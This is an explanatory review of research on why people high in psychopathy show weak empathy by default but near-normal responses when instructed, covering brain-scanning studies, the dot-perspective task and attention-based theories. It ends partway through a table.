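# Explaining the "can but don't" pattern of empathy in psychopathy

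## What does it mean to say that someone can empathise but doesn't?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combine callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Reduced empathy is one of its best-known features. In several experiments, though, people with high psychopathy scores responded weakly to other people's pain when given no instruction, but close to normally when told to empathise. Researchers disagree about why the instruction made a difference.

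*People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (University of Groningen, 2013) describes a brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues. Patients with psychopathy in Dutch forensic psychiatric care watched a short film of two hands, one hurting the other. When they had no task except to watch, brain regions that process movement, touch and emotion responded less than in a comparison group. When the experimenters showed the film again and asked them to feel with the people in it, the difference nearly vanished. These results are group averages, so some patients may have shown no such change.

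The scanner recorded a change in brain activity. The idea that these patients can empathise but don't do so unprompted is an interpretation of that change. A later review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural.

### Psychopathy and its measurement

Most studies of offenders use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files on them, and scores each of 20 items 0 if there is no evidence of the trait, 1 if there is some, or 2 if it is pervasive. Researchers commonly treat a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

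Eight of the items make up Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits. Ten make up Factor 2, the impulsive lifestyle and antisocial behaviour. The remaining two, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short-term marital relationships, count only towards the total. People can therefore reach the cut-off of 30 with quite different combinations of traits. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) included 178 men at or above the cut-off, and their Factor 1 scores ranged from 8 to the maximum of 16. Some of these "high psychopathy" men therefore had half the interpersonal and emotional score of others, which matters when studying empathy.

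The cut-off is a convention. It came from North American prisons, and European offenders score lower on average. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a study that used the German version of the checklist, cites a recommended international threshold of 25 but includes anyone who scored 20 or more. Radecki and colleagues put everyone with 20 or less in their low-psychopathy group, so a man who scored exactly 20 would qualify for the German sample but be in the low-psychopathy group of the American one. Such differences probably explain some of the variation in prevalence figures. Sources agree on roughly 1% of the general population, but for prisoners the University of Groningen gives 10% (of men), Radecki and colleagues up to 25%, and van Dongen (2020), in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, 20 to 30%.

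Raters do not always agree either. According to *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of the checklist in a Mexican prison, agreement between raters in everyday forensic practice has ranged from 0.45 (poor) to 0.92 (excellent), where 1 is perfect agreement. Research teams tend to do better than 0.45 because they train their raters and check some of the ratings.

Studies of offenders also need the right comparison group. Unlike most people outside, psychopathic prisoners have committed crimes and live in prison, and either could affect how they respond to a stranger's pain. To address this, *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders* (Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues, 2013) compared offenders with one another: 29 with low PCL-R scores, 33 with medium scores and 28 with high scores. It also included 28 men with no criminal record.

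Much other research skips prisons altogether and gives students or members of the public a questionnaire about their own traits. There is no interviewer and no file to set against the answers. The range is different too. As the Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* points out about one such sample, people can be high or low in psychopathic traits and still be perfectly normal. A result from students shows how empathy varies across mild differences in personality, and it takes a further assumption to extend the line to a man with a PCL-R score of 32. (The instrument and the population are separate matters. *Psychopathy, psychological distress, and treatment history among perpetrators of intimate partner femicide*, a study from Buenos Aires, used both the PCL-R and a self-report scale with people who had committed violent crimes.)

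### Sharing, understanding and caring

"Empathy" covers at least three things. Suppose a woman shuts her fingers in a car door while a colleague stands next to her.

If the colleague winces and feels some of her pain, that is affective empathy, the sharing of another person's emotional state. He may also work out that she is in pain and embarrassed, and that she would rather nobody made a fuss, which is cognitive empathy. And he may want her to be all right and go to find some ice, which is empathic concern.

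Any of these can occur without the others. The colleague might feel her pain so sharply that he walks away to stop feeling it. A first-aider might care a great deal without feeling any pain. Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, separates concern from affective empathy because feeling *for* someone does not require feeling what they feel. A blackmailer needs to understand fear very well, but need not share it or be troubled by it.

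In data from Radecki and colleagues, 804 prisoners filled in two scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the most widely used empathy questionnaire. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less empathic concern. Men with higher scores on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy, reported less perspective-taking, which is a form of cognitive empathy, even after the analysis accounted for their level of concern. Factor 2 therefore goes with some kind of cognitive shortfall, at least by the men's own account. This complicates a little the usual summary of psychopathy, that cognitive empathy is intact and affective empathy is not.

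Neither scale measures the sharing of feelings, and Lockwood notes that nothing else in the questionnaire specifically does, although many papers use the concern scale as if it did. Brain researchers study sharing through vicarious activation, in which watching another person activates regions that are also active during the observer's own actions, sensations or emotions. Lockwood calls this a proxy for empathy, but it is an imperfect one. For example, pictures of injured hands and feet activate regions that process touch, but this activity may reflect seeing movement and contact more than sharing pain.

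### Ability and propensity

Keysers and Gazzola, two of the researchers behind the Dutch scanning study, built on it in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014). They proposed that psychologists should distinguish the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so, rather than treat empathy as a single quantity. Ability is how much a person empathises under conditions that favour it, such as a direct request. (Other authors call this "capacity", and "capability" is the more general word.) Propensity is how readily the person empathises when nothing calls for it. On this account, the patients in the scanner had near-normal ability but low propensity. They argue that the distinction is crucial for describing empathy in autism as well as in psychopathy.

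Keysers and Gazzola also suggest that propensity might be the best predictor of costly helping, meaning help that requires the helper to give something up. For example, in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let participants give up money to reduce the strength of painful stimulation to another person. Propensity plausibly matters more than ability because nobody tells a passer-by to empathise with a stranger in need, so an ability that needs an instruction will mostly go unused. But the suggestion could be wrong, since someone with a low propensity may help out of duty or habit, or because others are watching.

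"Propensity" is a useful word because it describes behaviour without implying a cause, whereas "willingness" and "motivation" imply one. In *Empathy is a choice*, Huygen (2018) reports the message of a public lecture Keysers gave that year: everyone, even a psychopath, has the ability to empathise, but willingness varies. "Propensity" appears there in brackets as a synonym for willingness. A Scientific American blog post on the same research, *Empathy as a choice part 2*, asks whether people with psychopathy lack the ability to share emotions or "simply the motivation to do so". Both phrasings imply that anyone who can empathise but doesn't must be unwilling, when that person could equally have failed to notice what someone else was feeling. Unwillingness is one possible explanation for a low propensity to empathise.

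It is also unclear what "ability" means here. A patient who follows the instruction can bring his brain activity closer to the normal level, but the experiment does not show whether he is doing what the comparison group does without being asked.

### How ordinary tests confuse the two

Psychologists have traditionally treated empathy as a skill. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* (Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin, 2017) describes how researchers therefore tended to interpret a low questionnaire score or a poor task result as a sign of low ability. These results often did not justify that conclusion.

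The perspective-taking scale that the 804 prisoners filled in, for example, is meant to assess what its creator called the "tendency to spontaneously adopt" other people's point of view. Batchelder and colleagues repeat the observation that items of this sort begin with phrases such as "I try to" or "I tend to". A man who cannot imagine how an argument looks from the other side and a man who easily could but never bothers will both mark such a statement as untrue, so they get the same score. Factor 2 is therefore linked to a low propensity to take other people's perspective, but the scale doesn't show whether it is also linked to low ability.

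The wording seems to matter in practice. Batchelder and colleagues cite work by Ritter and others on narcissistic personality disorder, in which patients did well on tasks that involved working out what someone felt but scored low on the cognitive scales of the questionnaire. On emotional empathy, the patients rated themselves more highly than their task results warranted. Batchelder and colleagues responded with a new questionnaire with separate scores for ability and drive, each in a cognitive and an affective version, plus a fifth for emotional reactivity. That is an improvement, but they developed it with 101 students and staff at one British university and confirmed its structure in 211 other typical adults. Its ability scores are also still based on people's own opinions of their ability.

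Laboratory measures can mislead in the same direction. Most studies of emotion in psychopathy have used passive viewing, in which participants watch pictures or films with no instruction to feel anything or take anyone's perspective. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that the weak responses of psychopathic participants in these studies do not show that they are unable to respond normally, because someone who paid little attention to the pictures, or had little interest in responding, would produce the same result.

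Tests with a built-in prompt have the opposite problem. *Emotional Empathic Responses to Dynamic Negative Affective Stimuli Is Gender-Dependent* (Kuypers, 2017) used one such test, the Multifaceted Empathy Test, with healthy volunteers. Participants see 40 photographs of people in emotional states. For each, they pick the matching emotion from four words and then rate, from 1 to 9, how concerned they feel for the person. The questions direct their attention to that person's feelings. A good score is decent evidence of ability, at least for the word-choice part, where there is a right answer. It is much weaker evidence of how the participant responds outside the test, and Kuypers notes that people who do well on such tests do not necessarily do so in real life.

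### Three readings of the pattern

If people high in psychopathy do respond weakly to others' distress by default but nearly normally when asked to empathise, there are three possible explanations. The attention explanation is that a person focused on a goal does not take in distress that lies outside it, and the instruction works by making the other person's feelings the goal. The motivation explanation is that the person could engage with the distress but has little reason to, or has reasons to avoid it, and the instruction provides a reason to engage. This applies the general theory in Zaki's *Empathy* that people approach or avoid empathy according to their motives. The affective-deficit explanation is that the emotional response itself is impaired. The instruction then either partly compensates for the impairment or hides it, for example by prompting the person to reason about a feeling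 that others would simply have.

These readings can be combined, and one may fit some people better than others, but they lead to different accounts of what psychopathy is. If the attention reading is right, the coldness is partly a by-product of how a person processes information, and similar effects should appear in situations that involve no other people. On the motivation reading, the difference lies in what the person wants. On the affective-deficit reading, it lies in emotion, as it did in the older picture of psychopathy.

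Treatment also depends on the answer. Van Dongen reports that psychopathic individuals account for most failed treatment efforts and that no current treatment effectively addresses the personality as a whole. The University of Groningen drew the hopeful conclusion from the scanning study that therapists might spend less effort on building a capacity for empathy and more on getting patients to use the one they have. That advice makes sense if the problem is attention or motivation, though the first would call for practice in noticing people and the second for a reason to care about them. If the emotional response stays impaired, therapy of this kind may mostly make patients better at giving the expected answer.

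It seems easier to blame a man who could have felt for his victim and preferred not to than one who never registered his victim's fear. But much depends on what "could have" means, and philosophers' accounts of ability differ. The Scientific American post, which favours the motivation reading, explicitly warns readers not to infer that the deficits are the person's fault, because differences in how people respond to others appear early in development.

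The distinction also matters for testing any agent, human or artificial, whose behaviour depends on whether someone has asked for it. An examiner who only watches may report an inability that the agent doesn't have, while one who only gives instructions may certify a disposition that the agent rarely shows once the examiner has gone. Testing both with and without instructions reveals the gap between the two, as it did in the Dutch scanner study, but the size of the gap does not identify its cause.

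## How good is the evidence for the pattern?

The "can but don't" pattern combines two claims that need different evidence. Researchers have to find a difference between groups to support "don't", and most psychology experiments are designed to do this. Supporting "can" requires showing that a difference is small or absent, which takes more participants and a different kind of analysis. The evidence for "can" could therefore be poor even where the evidence for "don't" is good.

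Most of the evidence comes from four studies. In three, researchers scanned the brains of people looking at films or pictures. In the fourth, researchers timed prisoners on a simple visual task.

### Three scanning studies

The first study was a Dutch experiment by Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013), *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, which compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 control subjects. Participants watched films of two hands meeting in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way, both without and with instructions. Afterwards, one of the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands inside the scanner. According to the University of Groningen, the aim was to locate the brain regions that process such interactions.

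This gave the researchers a reason to look at those regions other than the groups happening to differ there. That matters because the instruction "markedly reduced" the gap between the groups in these regions, and a gap that stands out partly by luck tends to shrink when measured again, with or without an instruction.

The order of the viewings is a bigger problem. The uninstructed viewing had to come first, since participants who had already practised empathising might have carried on doing it. But everyone was therefore watching the films for the second time when they were asked to empathise. If the control subjects' responses faded with repetition more than the patients' did, the gap between the groups would have narrowed even without the instruction. A further group who watched twice without instruction would show how much repetition contributed.

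Arbuckle and Shane (2017), in *Up-regulation of neural indicators of empathic concern in an offender population*, showed offenders pictures of people in pain and asked them either to look as they normally would or to try to raise or lower their concern for the people. It is the only one of the three scanning studies in which the instruction was about caring rather than feeling. Matthew Shane summarises the result in a later paper with Lindsay Groat, *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018). Offenders with high psychopathy scores responded less than others when they simply looked, in regions including the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which are active in many emotional states. As in the Dutch study, the instruction reduced or removed the difference.

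In their 2018 study, Shane and Groat recruited people on probation or parole around Albuquerque, New Mexico. They analysed data from 67 of them: 23 with PCL-R totals of 20 or less, 29 with totals between 21 and 29, and 15 with totals of 30 or more. Each trial began with the word "watch", "increase" or "decrease". A picture then appeared for six seconds, and the participant rated their emotional reaction from 1 to 4. Of the 72 pictures, 54 were unpleasant (snakes, spiders, burn victims, dead bodies, people crying) and 18 were neutral. The researchers didn't teach participants how to change their emotions, because they wanted to know whether participants could do it by any method.

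When participants simply watched, the unpleasant pictures produced widespread brain activity in the low and middle groups. In the high group, only small areas of the right amygdala and the visual cortex became more active. When participants tried to increase their emotion, activity rose strongly in all three groups, including in the left insula and the anterior cingulate. Shane and Groat found no region where it rose less in the high group than in the others.

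An advantage of this study over the Dutch one is that all the participants were offenders. But it did not test empathy, because someone can react strongly to a picture of a spider, for example, without empathising with anyone. Shane and Groat deliberately asked about participants' own emotions. They worried that participants in the earlier studies had responded to the instruction by thinking harder about another person's pain, without feeling anything themselves, and hoped their approach would reduce this risk. The result supports "can but don't" for unpleasant emotion in general, but only indirectly for empathy.

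Shane worked on two of the three studies, so the scanning evidence comes from just two research groups. Shane and Groat also describe two older, preliminary studies of bodily responses, in which participants watched emotional material normally or tried to experience or suppress their emotions. One team found no physiological differences between people with high and low psychopathy scores, so it didn't find even the weak default response. The other found only a vague link between the emotional traits of psychopathy and heart rate variability. Neither result strongly supports the pattern.

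### When a difference stops being significant

The scanning results do not show that psychopaths' brains respond normally when they try to empathize, though they are often described that way in everyday summaries. A result that is not statistically significant may mean that two groups do not differ, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

If patients who are trying to empathise still responded half a standard deviation less than control subjects who are trying, that would be a meaningful deficit. With groups of 18 and 26, as in the Dutch study, a standard test at the usual 5% threshold would detect it only a little over a third of the time. Even if the two groups' averages were exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.6 standard deviations either side of zero. Shane and Groat's study was similarly insensitive, with only 15 people in its high group.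 Whole-brain analyses are less sensitive still, because researchers test thousands of locations at once and have to set a stricter threshold for each.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to argue that two groups are equal. They decide in advance on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. If they set that limit at 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of success, assuming the groups really were equal. No study of instructed empathy in psychopathy has come near that size. Meffert and colleagues word their conclusion with some care. Their title says "relatively normal", and their abstract describes the difference as smaller without claiming that it had disappeared.

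Better evidence for the pattern comes from testing whether the gap shrinks with an instruction by more than chance would explain, which is called an interaction. A group difference that is significant without an instruction but not with one does not by itself show that the instruction did anything, since the two results may fall just either side of the threshold. Shane and Groat report a significant interaction in the left insula. Across the whole sample, people with higher PCL-R totals had weaker left-insula responses when they watched, but not when they tried to increase their emotion. This held after controlling for drug use and IQ. They had chosen the region in advance, from a meta-analysis of emotion studies by other researchers, but it was one of five such regions and the only one for which they report an interaction.

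Some of Shane and Groat's other comparisons are weaker than they look. To compare the groups across the whole brain under "increase", they subtracted the activity under "watch", so they were comparing how much each group's activity rose. Equal rises would leave any gap between the groups unchanged. For example, if one group goes from 10 to 15 and another from 5 to 10, the second is still 5 behind.

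The researchers also compared the high group's responses under "increase" with the other groups' responses under "watch", in the five regions chosen in advance, and found no significant difference even at a lenient threshold. In other words, people high in psychopathy who were trying responded about as strongly as other people who were not. This would be surprising if they had no capacity for emotion, but it is a lower standard than matching other people's responses when everyone is trying.

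### Effort, attention and feeling

When participants followed the "decrease" instruction and tried to dampen their emotions, several brain regions became more active than when they simply watched, including the insula on both sides and the cingulate cortex. No region became less active, although emotional regions should have. The participants' ratings, however, moved in the expected direction. On the scale from 1 to 4, unpleasant pictures averaged 2.39 under "watch", 2.77 under "increase" and 2.10 under "decrease".

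The obvious explanation is that any instruction makes people concentrate, and these regions respond to concentration as well as to emotion, so the rise in activity under the "increase" instruction might not reflect emotion either. The same worry applies to the Dutch study, which had no instruction to feel less.

Shane and Groat anticipated this objection. They argue that raising and lowering an emotion take similar effort, so subtracting activity under "decrease" from activity under "increase" should cancel out the effort. After this subtraction, they still found more activity under "increase" in the left insula and amygdala, the thalamus, the anterior cingulate and the visual cortex.

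This makes it less likely that effort explains everything. But the subtraction only works if both instructions also make people pay equal attention to the picture, and they may not. People can easily feel less about a burn victim by looking at the corner of the screen and thinking about something else. The extra activity in the visual cortex would fit with that.

The low-psychopathy group is also a puzzle. Only the middle and high groups showed the pattern that Shane and Groat treat as a sign of real emotion. In the low group, "increase" produced more activity than "decrease" only in the visual cortex, and less in several frontal and parietal areas. Shane and Groat suggest that people with higher scores may have a wider range between their strongest and weakest responses. That is possible, but it would still be strange for a good marker of emotion to fail in the people with the fewest psychopathic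 traits.

A different problem is that the "don't" half of the pattern does not appear in the ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the instructions did not affect the groups' ratings in significantly different ways. This is encouraging for Shane and Groat, since the high group reported as much emotion as the others when trying to feel it. But the high group also reported about as much emotion as the others when just watching, even though their brain responses were weaker then.

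Either the weaker brain activity did not correspond to weaker feelings, or the ratings were inaccurate. The ratings could be inaccurate because lying is one of the traits that the PCL-R measures, and because a four-point scale is coarse. However, Shane and Groat found that participants' ratings rose and fell with their brain activity from one trial to the next, and that the match was closer in people with higher PCL-R scores. Pressing buttons at random would not produce this match, but following instructions might, because a person who sees the word "increase" may both try harder and choose a higher number.

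More generally, an instruction to empathize tells participants what the researchers hope to see. Brain activity is harder to fake than a rating, but participants can honestly produce it in more than one way. A patient who hears "feel with these people" might share the feeling, imagine his own hand in the same position, or work out what the other person must be going through. The scans are compatible with two descriptions of the Dutch experiment. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* treats it as a test of "affective theory of mind", a form of cognitive empathy, while Meffert and colleagues present it as a study of how people represent others' actions, emotions and sensations with the brain regions that handle their own.

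Some of the public claims went further than the data. As Yandell reported in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers told BBC News that psychopathic criminals don't lack empathy but "have a switch to turn it on and off". In the experiment, though, the men were responding to a researcher's request, which doesn't show that they can turn empathy on and off at will, still less that they do so when it is useful to them. The University of Groningen's announcement was more careful, calling for further research into whether people with psychopathy can turn their empathy on and off to suit a social situation.

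A little of the evidence concerns behaviour rather than brain activity. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, Mayer and colleagues (2018) showed violent offenders and a comparison group videos meant to induce empathy, along with control videos. After each video, participants played a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The offenders shared less than the comparison group overall, but both groups shared substantially more after the empathy videos. This suggests that prompting can affect how violent offenders behave. But the prompt was a moving video rather than an instruction to empathise, and an average increase among violent offenders does not show that the most psychopathic among them gave more.

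### The dot-perspective task

The fourth study avoids several of these problems because the researchers did not ask anyone to feel anything. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers of Yale University tested 106 prisoners with the dot-perspective task.

In this task, the participant sees a room on a screen with a figure, or avatar, standing in the middle. Suppose she faces the left wall, which has two dots on it, and a third dot is on the wall behind her. The participant can see three dots, but the avatar could see only two. Before the room appears, the participant gets a prompt, either "you" or "she", and a digit. Once it appears, he presses a key as quickly as possible to indicate whether the digit matches the number of dots visible from that point of view.

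| Prompt | Digit | Dots in front of the avatar | Dots behind her | Correct answer | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Faster |
| You | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Slower: altercentric interference |
| She | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Faster |
| She | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Slower: egocentric interference |

People are slower to confirm that the avatar sees two dots when they themselves see three, because their own view interferes with their answer (egocentric interference). A second delay, altercentric interference, is more surprising because it occurs after the prompt "you", when the avatar is irrelevant and the participant only has to count all the dots. People typically take about 50 milliseconds longer if she sees a different number of dots than they do, according to Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalising*. On the standard interpretation, people work out what she sees without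 meaning to, and the result competes with their own answer.

Drayton and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners had as much egocentric interference as other prisoners but lacked altercentric interference. Prisoners with less altercentric interference tended to have more assault charges. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* adds that the avatar wore an inmate's clothes. It also reports Baskin-Sommers's interpretation that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only if they have a specific goal.

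One real strength of the design is that the psychopathic prisoners' supposed deficit showed up as an advantage, because the avatar slowed them down less. In most tests, bored or uncooperative participants score poorly, and researchers may mistake this for a deficit. Here it is hard to see how the prisoners could have gained their advantage by not trying, and they are also unlikely to have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

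The evidence for the "can" half is less convincing. As in the scanning studies, it depends on a failure to find a difference, here in egocentric interference. The task is also very easy, because a participant can answer the "she" questions by counting the dots on the wall that the avatar faces, without thinking about her mind. Counting dots from someone else's position is very different from understanding that she is frightened, and even more different from sharing her fear.

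### Does the task measure perspective-taking?

Psychologists also disagree about whether altercentric interference has anything to do with other minds. The alternative explanation is that the avatar directs attention like a signpost. Her head and body point left, so the participant's attention goes left. This helps if all the dots are there, but if one is on the other wall, the participant takes longer to find it. Cecilia Heyes, who developed this account, calls it submentalising because a simpler process produces what looks like mind-reading.

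The easiest way to test this is to replace the avatar with something that has a direction but no mind. Researchers have found similar delays with arrows, and Gardner and Thorn mention an experiment in which even the direction of a desk fan had an effect. Others have kept the avatar but blocked her view. If the delay comes from working out what she sees, it should disappear when she cannot see the dots. Some teams found that an opaque barrier removed the interference, but others found that it made no difference. In a well-known experiment, Furlanetto and colleagues found interference when the avatar wore see-through goggles but not when she wore opaque ones, but another team failed to replicate this.

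Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, tried both approaches. Santos also co-wrote the prison study, published the same month. In their first experiment, 49 adults recruited online saw either a man or an arrow in a room with up to 12 squares on the walls, and marked the number of squares on a sliding scale. This measured how far their answers drifted towards the man's view, whereas earlier researchers had only measured response times. Both kinds of interference appeared and were just as strong with the arrow as with the man. In the second experiment, a new version of the goggles test, the researchers found no altercentric interference in response times but some sign of it in accuracy.

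Marshall and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the man caused interference through perspective-taking and the arrow caused it by directing attention. This is possible, because two different processes can cause equal delays. But since the arrow had the same effect as the man, the effect alone is not evidence of perspective-taking, and that explanation needs other support.

Some findings suggest that the central figure is more than a signpost. Marshall and colleagues describe a study by Nielsen and others in which interference was greatest when the figure was a person, and only then was it related to participants' self-reported empathy and perspective-taking. Drayton, Santos and others found that White participants took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one, which is hard to explain if the avatar is merely a signpost. *Does interference between self and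 other perspectives in theory of mind tasks* reports that altercentric interference was unrelated to participants' performance on tests of general mental control, which counts against one simpler explanation but not against the signpost account.

Pesimena and Soranzo (2022), in *Both the domain-general and the mentalising processes affect visual perspective taking*, argue that attention and mentalising both contribute. As Gardner and Thorn describe the experiment, the central figure was a dragon. For some participants, it had an arrow-shaped tail that pointed the opposite way from its head, so it had no clear direction overall. With this dragon, the delay disappeared but the extra errors remained, and Pesimena and Soranzo attributed the errors to mentalising. Gardner and Thorn reply that the dragon may have drawn attention towards its head on some trials and its tail on others, which would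 obscure the effect of attention without removing it.

Gardner and Thorn's own solution was to change the order of events. In the original task, participants see the digit and then respond to the scene containing the avatar. Gardner and Thorn showed the scene first, removed it, and then showed the digit in the middle of the screen, so that nothing drew attention to one side as participants responded. In their first experiment, with 77 adults, the altercentric delay was about 15 milliseconds, compared with the usual 50 or so. Across four experiments, the change weakened the delays for both avatars and arrows. Extra errors persisted, but only when participants had to switch between their own perspective and the avatar's. Gardner and Thorn conclude that shifts of attention explain the response-time effects in the original task, and they name the prison study among those whose validity this calls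 into question.

That conclusion seems right for response times, which matters because the result in psychopathy was also about speed. In *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, Jones describes it as a link between higher total psychopathy scores and faster responses when prisoners judged their own perspective. If the avatar's direction causes the delay, the psychopathic prisoners' attention may have followed her less, and they did not necessarily fail to take her perspective. This would still be an interesting difference between them and other prisoners, but researchers would need to show that it has something to do with people.

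Running the task with an arrow would help, because if psychopathic prisoners are also less distracted by an arrow, the difference is probably a general one in attention. Jones and Waller (2020), in *Investigating the Operationalization of Spontaneous Perspective-Taking*, designed this comparison for 440 members of the American public, showing some an arrow and others an avatar of their own race and gender. They predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would experience less interference from the avatar but not from the arrow. Their poster gives the design and predictions but no results, and the study would not show whether the same pattern holds in prisoners with much higher scores.

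### Stronger responses to violent films

Most of the doubt in the research so far concerns "can", but a Finnish study also casts doubt on "don't". Nummenmaa, Lukkarinen and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, scanned 19 men serving sentences in Turku Prison for murder, manslaughter, attempted manslaughter or grievous bodily harm, and 19 men of similar age from outside. The participants watched clips from Hollywood films, some of them violent, as they would at home or in a cinema, with no other task. On the "can but don't" account, the offenders should have responded weakly during this passive viewing.

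Violent scenes activated the insula on both sides, the cingulate cortex, the thalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex more strongly in the offenders than in the comparison group. The insula and cingulate are among the regions where earlier researchers had found weak responses in psychopathy. Nummenmaa and colleagues write that they have "no clear explanation" for the conflict with the Dutch study. They suggest that the difference may come from the amount of violence, since fights and assaults differ a lot from minor pain to a hand, or from the richness of a film compared with a controlled laboratory clip.

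The result does not refute the "don't" part of the pattern, partly because of who took part. The offenders' average PCL-R total was 26.47, so many would have scored below the common cut-off of 30. Some were on medication, and the study had no comparison group of non-psychopathic offenders, though Nummenmaa and colleagues say one would have been desirable.

The researchers also scanned 100 people from the general population who had completed a psychopathy questionnaire. In this group, stronger responses to violence were associated mainly with impulsive, short-tempered traits and only weakly with callous ones. If the same is true of the prisoners, their result may reflect these impulsive traits (Factor 2) more than the emotional coldness that the "can but don't" pattern is about.

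It is also unclear what the extra activity means. A man whose insula responds strongly to a filmed fight might be feeling the victim's pain, but he might also be excited, preparing for a threat, or remembering a fight of his own. Nummenmaa and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects poor inhibitory control under provocation, not extra empathy. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two findings, but by the same reasoning, reduced activity in these regions need not mean reduced empathy. The Dutch team's case is somewhat stronger because they located their regions by having participants experience the same kinds of touch themselves, but some of the same uncertainty remains.

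Other studies don't always find weak default responses either. Nummenmaa and colleagues cite earlier scanning studies in which psychopathic participants responded more strongly than others to emotional material, typically fearful faces. Shane and Groat found no group difference under "watch" in the amygdala, a region that theories of psychopathy often treat as central. But they also point out that low emotional response is perhaps the most widely reported finding in the field. Many people with psychopathy probably do respond weakly by default in many situations, but this probably depends more on what they are looking at than the usual summary implies.

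### Replication

Shane and Groat described their findings as preliminary until repeated in a larger sample. A little-noticed replication from 2024 to 2026 may exist, but the recent work closest to these experiments addresses other questions. Gardner and Thorn tested ordinary adults, and *EEG correlates of egocentric and altercentric biases in forensic cases* examines the two kinds of interference in offenders with borderline personality disorder. An older and larger scanning study bears directly on the instruction effect. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners and found that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in those with high psychopathy scores.

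A good replication would compare psychopathic offenders with other offenders, include a group who see the material twice without instruction, and state in advance how small any remaining difference must be to count as normal. Recruiting enough participants is the hardest part, but it is feasible. Radecki and colleagues' study of brain structure had nearly ten times as many psychopathic participants as the Dutch experiment.

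## Does attention fixed on a goal shut out other people's distress?

The attention explanation comes mainly from Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his collaborators. It did not start as a theory of empathy. In 1980, Gorenstein and Newman proposed that psychopathic people who are pursuing a goal have trouble shifting their attention to anything unrelated to it. If that is right, they miss other people's distress for the same reason they miss things like the risk of arrest and their own long-term interests.

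### Response modulation

Psychopathic people supposedly lack what Newman calls response modulation, the ability to pause what they are doing to take in and evaluate something unexpected.

Suppose a man is trying to talk an elderly neighbour into lending him her savings. His attention narrows early to whatever bears on getting the money, such as what she says about her bank, before he has worked out what else is going on. Then her voice starts to shake. Most people would notice this without trying to, and it would interrupt them, if only for a moment. But he barely processes it because it has nothing to do with his goal, so nothing prompts him to reconsider, and he carries on. He also learns little from the episode, because he never connected her distress with what he was doing.

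The early narrowing is a later addition to the theory. Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman explain in *Impaired Integration in Psychopathy* (2015) that the original version described a difficulty in shifting attention away from a goal. In 2011, Newman's group proposed that the shift fails because of an "attention bottleneck", which makes psychopathic people process information one piece at a time. On this account, once they have settled on a goal, they delay processing everything else, and much of it they never process.

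Attention fixed on a goal would explain some odd combinations of skill and recklessness. *Altering the Cognitive-Affective Dysfunctions of Psychopathic and Externalizing Offender Subtypes* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2015) gives the example of someone who controls his behaviour well enough to con people, but then seeks publicity for the con while the police are looking for him.

If the theory is right, psychopathic people should also miss things that have no emotional content, and this should sometimes help them. Hamilton and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeier, Maxwell and Newman in which participants responded to a target while conflicting information appeared elsewhere. When a cue had told them where to look, the conflicting information interfered less with psychopathic participants than with others. Without the cue, it interfered with everyone about equally. In another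 experiment, offenders memorised a list of words and then took a surprise test on details such as each word's colour and location. People normally remember such details better when the word is emotional. This benefit was smaller in offenders with higher psychopathy scores, although they remembered the emotional words as well as others did.

### Fear that depends on the task

The best-known experiments in this tradition concern fear. People flinch harder at a sudden noise when they are already afraid, an effect called fear-potentiated startle. Researchers can therefore use the size of the flinch to measure fear without asking about it. Many had found the effect weak in psychopathy and concluded that psychopathic people have little capacity for fear.

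In 2010, Newman's group showed 125 prisoners letters whose colour signalled whether an electric shock might follow. Prisoners with high PCL-R scores had a normal startle response when they had to sort the letters by colour, but a significantly weaker one than other prisoners when the task directed their attention away from the colour. The results hardly changed when the researchers used Factor 1 scores instead of total scores, so the findings seem to apply to the emotional side of psychopathy and not only to impulsiveness.

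The same group tested 87 other prisoners in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011), this time also varying the order of events. In this kind of task, the participant sees a box and a letter, one shortly after the other. A red box means a shock may follow, and a green box means he is safe. He has to report either the colour of the box or whether the letter is a capital.

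| What he has to report | What appears first | Startle in psychopathic prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the box | Box | No deficit found |
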